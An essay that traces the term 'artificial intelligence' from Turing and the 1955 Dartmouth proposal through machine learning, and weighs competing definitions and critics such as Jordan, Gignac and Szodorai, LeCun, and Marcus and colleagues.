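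Developers of language models now roughly follow Turing's plan for educating a machine, training the models first on text and later with rewards. Turing also predicted that the teacher would often not know what was going on inside the pupil. His least accurate guess was that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child, since a language model needs much more text than a child does.

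Turing valued learning mainly as a quick way to produce a machine that could think. His paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" hardly uses the word "intelligence" after its title, as the philosopher Kenny Easwaran pointed out in a comment at Daily Nous.

### The Dartmouth proposal

Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) used the name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which outlined a two-month study by ten people. According to the Computer History Museum's *The 1956 Dartmouth Workshop and its Immediate Consequences*, they sent the proposal to the Rockefeller Foundation, and it was apparently the first document to contain the phrase.

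The study would start from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described so exactly that a machine could simulate it. The wording makes learning one feature of intelligence among several. The proposal's seven topics included language, abstraction, creativity and the efficiency of calculation, as well as "neuron nets" and self-improvement. Of the four proposers, Marvin Minsky had already written his doctoral thesis on neural nets, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM had simulated them, and Claude Shannon had worked on the design of learning machines.

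The name "artificial intelligence" originally covered neural networks, but its meaning was broader than machine learning.

### How one branch took the name of the whole

Over the following decades, AI researchers tried logical reasoning, planning and reasoning with probabilities as well as learning from data. According to *Statistics at a Crossroads; Who is for the Challenge?* (2025), people who considered themselves AI researchers popularised the term "machine learning" for learning from data in the 1980s. Machine learning then became a field with its own conferences and close ties to statistics. After about 2012, neural networks became so good at recognising images and speech, and later at producing text, that "AI" came to mean mostly neural networks. Many people now also use it for almost any system that makes decisions from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

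### Four readings of the name

As the name of a research field, "artificial intelligence" covers whatever comes out of the project that McCarthy and colleagues began, whether or not the result is intelligent. A field can be named after a goal it hasn't reached, just as people can do research on fusion power before anyone has built a fusion power station. The name clearly covers neural networks, since they were on the project's original list of topics.

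The name can also mean machines that do tasks which need intelligence when people do them. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, trace this reading to Minsky. Critics of the reading call it circular because it doesn't explain what intelligence in people is. That is not a serious problem in practice, since most people would agree that translating a contract takes intelligence. But the reading is very broad. Long division takes some intelligence in a child, so a pocket calculator counts as artificial intelligence under this reading.

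On a more demanding reading, the name means machines with general intelligence. Chen and colleagues concluded that such machines already exist. Dhar and colleagues would avoid the question by dropping the word "intelligence" and measuring generality, which they define as a model's average performance over a wide range of tasks. They found that users did not reliably prefer models with higher scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles. But someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts, so much of the disagreement about intelligence would carry over to generality.

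Finally, the name can mean machines that learn as animals do, from their own continuing experience. Sutton's squirrel sets this standard.

| Reading of the name | Deep Blue | MENACE | Frozen language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the research field | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does tasks that need intelligence in people | Yes | Yes, one simple game | Yes |
| Has general intelligence | No | No | Disputed |
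| Learns as animals do | No | Partly | Only within a conversation |

Of the three, Michie's matchboxes come closest to the animal reading, although they are by far the least capable. Much of the argument over whether neural networks are "really" AI comes from people using different rows of this table.

### Jordan's complaint

Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, helped build machine learning as a field. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026), he has never thought of himself as an AI researcher. HEC Paris reports that he is uncomfortable with the term "AI" and "particularly hates the term AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In a 2018 essay, summarised in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he argued for less hype and for treating the subject as a branch of engineering centred on people.

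Jordan distinguishes trying to imitate human intelligence from using computers to extend what people can do, as a search engine does, and from building networks of devices that make huge numbers of decisions in areas such as transport, medicine and finance. He told The Institute (2021), an engineering magazine, that people wrongly attribute the progress to "some kind of intelligent thought in computers".

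He is right about much of what companies sell as AI. A program that predicts which parcels will arrive late learns from data, but nobody built it to simulate a feature of intelligence, and "statistics" would describe it better. His complaint fits language models less well, because their developers openly try to reproduce human abilities. In *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says* (Pretz, 2021), he said that AI systems had human-level skill only in low-level pattern recognition and merely imitated human thought. That was reasonable in 2021, but it doesn't fit systems that prove theorems no person had managed to prove.

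### Achievement and intelligence

Gignac and Szodorai (2024) make a more precise objection in *Defining intelligence*, where they define intelligence, in people and machines alike, as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal. They call success at something one has studied or practised achievement, and outstanding success after long practice expertise. Passing the bar examination shows achievement, because law graduates study for it.

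Their best example is memory for digits. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two students who practised for about 250 hours reached 68 and 82, and the first later reached 106. But such gains stay narrow. In another experiment, training on digits did not improve people's memory for letters. The students' scores rose far more than the general ability such scores normally indicate.

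Gignac and Szodorai argue that AI developers often do the same thing to their machines. Psychologists restrict access to many intelligence tests so that nobody can practise, but some developers train systems on the same type of puzzle they later test them on. According to one review of such systems, the 60 puzzles in a standard human test were too few to train on.

They also reject the view that intelligence is the ability to learn. In the model of human abilities they favour, learning efficiency is only one of 17 broad abilities. Another is processing speed, which psychologists can measure by briefly showing people two lines and asking which is longer. Healthy adults typically need to see the lines for about 45 milliseconds, and people who need less time tend to do better on complex mental tests (a correlation of about −0.5 between viewing time and score). The task requires almost no learning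 or knowledge, so something other than learning seems to contribute to test scores. But quick perception may also help people learn, so the result doesn't show that processing speed and learning are independent.

### Whether the same standard would disqualify educated people

A common reply to such arguments is that educated people also get their skills from training. A doctor spends years studying textbooks and practice cases, and nobody considers her unintelligent because of it.

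The reply works against the crude claim that an ability can't be intelligent if it came from training data, since that would mean hardly any adults are intelligent. As it stands, it doesn't work against Gignac and Szodorai, because they apply their standard to people too. They would count the doctor's exam results as achievement and judge her intelligence by how she handles a case unlike any she has studied.

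However, they don't keep to this rule. Their example of a well-scored test question asks for the meaning of "ambiguous", which nobody can know without having come across the word. Four of the 17 abilities in their model are kinds of acquired knowledge. If words learned from reading count towards a person's intelligence, it is hard to see why words learned from training data should count only as achievement. People don't learn the words for the sake of the test, but a language model's developers don't usually collect text for that purpose either.

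Tim Maudlin raised a different doubt about using the same standard. Shoppers can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but a glance would not be enough if they knew that many people were making imitations. Similarly, good answers are weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine if we know that it might have memorised them. This doubt is a sound reason to test machines on new problems, but it becomes weaker as they solve them.

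In 2024 Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the evidence supported artificial achievement and expertise rather than artificial intelligence. Since then, models have achieved many novel goals, including learning unfamiliar games and proving conjectures that had been open for decades. Gignac and Szodorai's distinction between achievement and intelligence is still useful, but their conclusion about machines is out of date.

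### The house cat

Yann LeCun has argued for years, and again in 2026, that language models fall short of a house cat. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes him as one of the godfathers of modern AI, so he is not hostile to neural networks in general. He argues that a cat knows how objects move, remembers what has happened to it, and can plan a series of jumps to the top of a cupboard, all without language. Brown University roboticists make a related argument in *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026). ChatGPT can write a sonnet on demand, as Turing suggested a machine might be asked to do, but they don't think this fluency amounts to intelligence.

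The comparison is useful for showing what a frozen model lacks, since a cat keeps what it learns from one day to the next. It is less useful as a ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, so it has no single place on a scale that runs from simple animals up to people. Deciding whether a cat or a language model is more intelligent requires first deciding whether stalking a bird matters more than following a proof, since each can do only one of the two.

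Chen and colleagues answer the related objection that intelligence needs a body by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was plainly intelligent though he could hardly move. But Hawking became ill only as a young man, after a normal childhood of moving about and handling things. Like Molaison's amnesia, his illness shows what a person can lose and still be intelligent, but it is little evidence of what someone needs to become intelligent.

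Interpreting the name in terms of animal intelligence also came later. The Dartmouth proposal doesn't mention animals, and Turing had a low opinion of their minds. He compared a mind to an atomic pile, in which a neutron from outside may die away or set off a growing reaction, and thought that in animals an idea always dies away. But he did suggest giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English as one teaches a child, which is closer to what LeCun wants. He also proposed starting with chess, and thought researchers should try both approaches.

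### The letter to *Nature*

Chen and colleagues' claim that general intelligence had arrived soon drew a reply in the same journal, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of its three authors, posted a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, on his website. In it, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that success on tests is poor evidence of general intelligence, because developers can train for the tests and because very different processes can produce similar behaviour.

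They illustrate the point about processes with a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then sorted new photographs correctly. The experiment didn't show that the birds could reason flexibly about anything else. Their evidence about machines comes from a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The models and the people often reached the same verdict but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people often withheld judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently.

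The study shows that the models worked differently from people and judged uncertainty worse, but not that they worked unintelligently. Overconfidence is common among intelligent people too. The letter's argument about mathematics is weaker now than when it was published. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted the open problems that models had solved by then, partly because some were obscure. Months later, in November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem.

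They also accuse others of weakening the definition of general intelligence, and cite Legg and Hutter's formula as the original standard. That formula does not depend on how an agent works inside, so they cannot consistently use it as their standard and also object to definitions based on behaviour.

### Whether the definition keeps getting stricter

Defenders of AI make the opposite accusation, that critics adopt a stricter definition of intelligence after each success. Chess once seemed to require thought, but after Deep Blue many people decided it required only calculation.

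Some of this revision is reasonable, since Deep Blue showed that chess was a worse sign of general ability than people had thought. But a stricter definition is suspect when its only advantage is that it excludes the latest machine.

The accusation can be tested against aims written down before any of the successes. The 1955 proposal set out to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. Language models plainly do the first and third, and their results on puzzles with unfamiliar rules are good evidence of the second. The defenders are right about these three aims, and anyone who still denies that the project has succeeded in them is using a stricter standard than its founders did. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, for example, fault models for lacking persistent goals, which was not among the proposal's aims.

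McCarthy and colleagues thought that a truly intelligent machine would "probably" improve itself. Language models can write better tools and notes for themselves, and they help develop their successors, but a frozen network does not change as it works. Critics who ask for a machine that goes on learning are repeating a demand from the proposal that gave the field its name.
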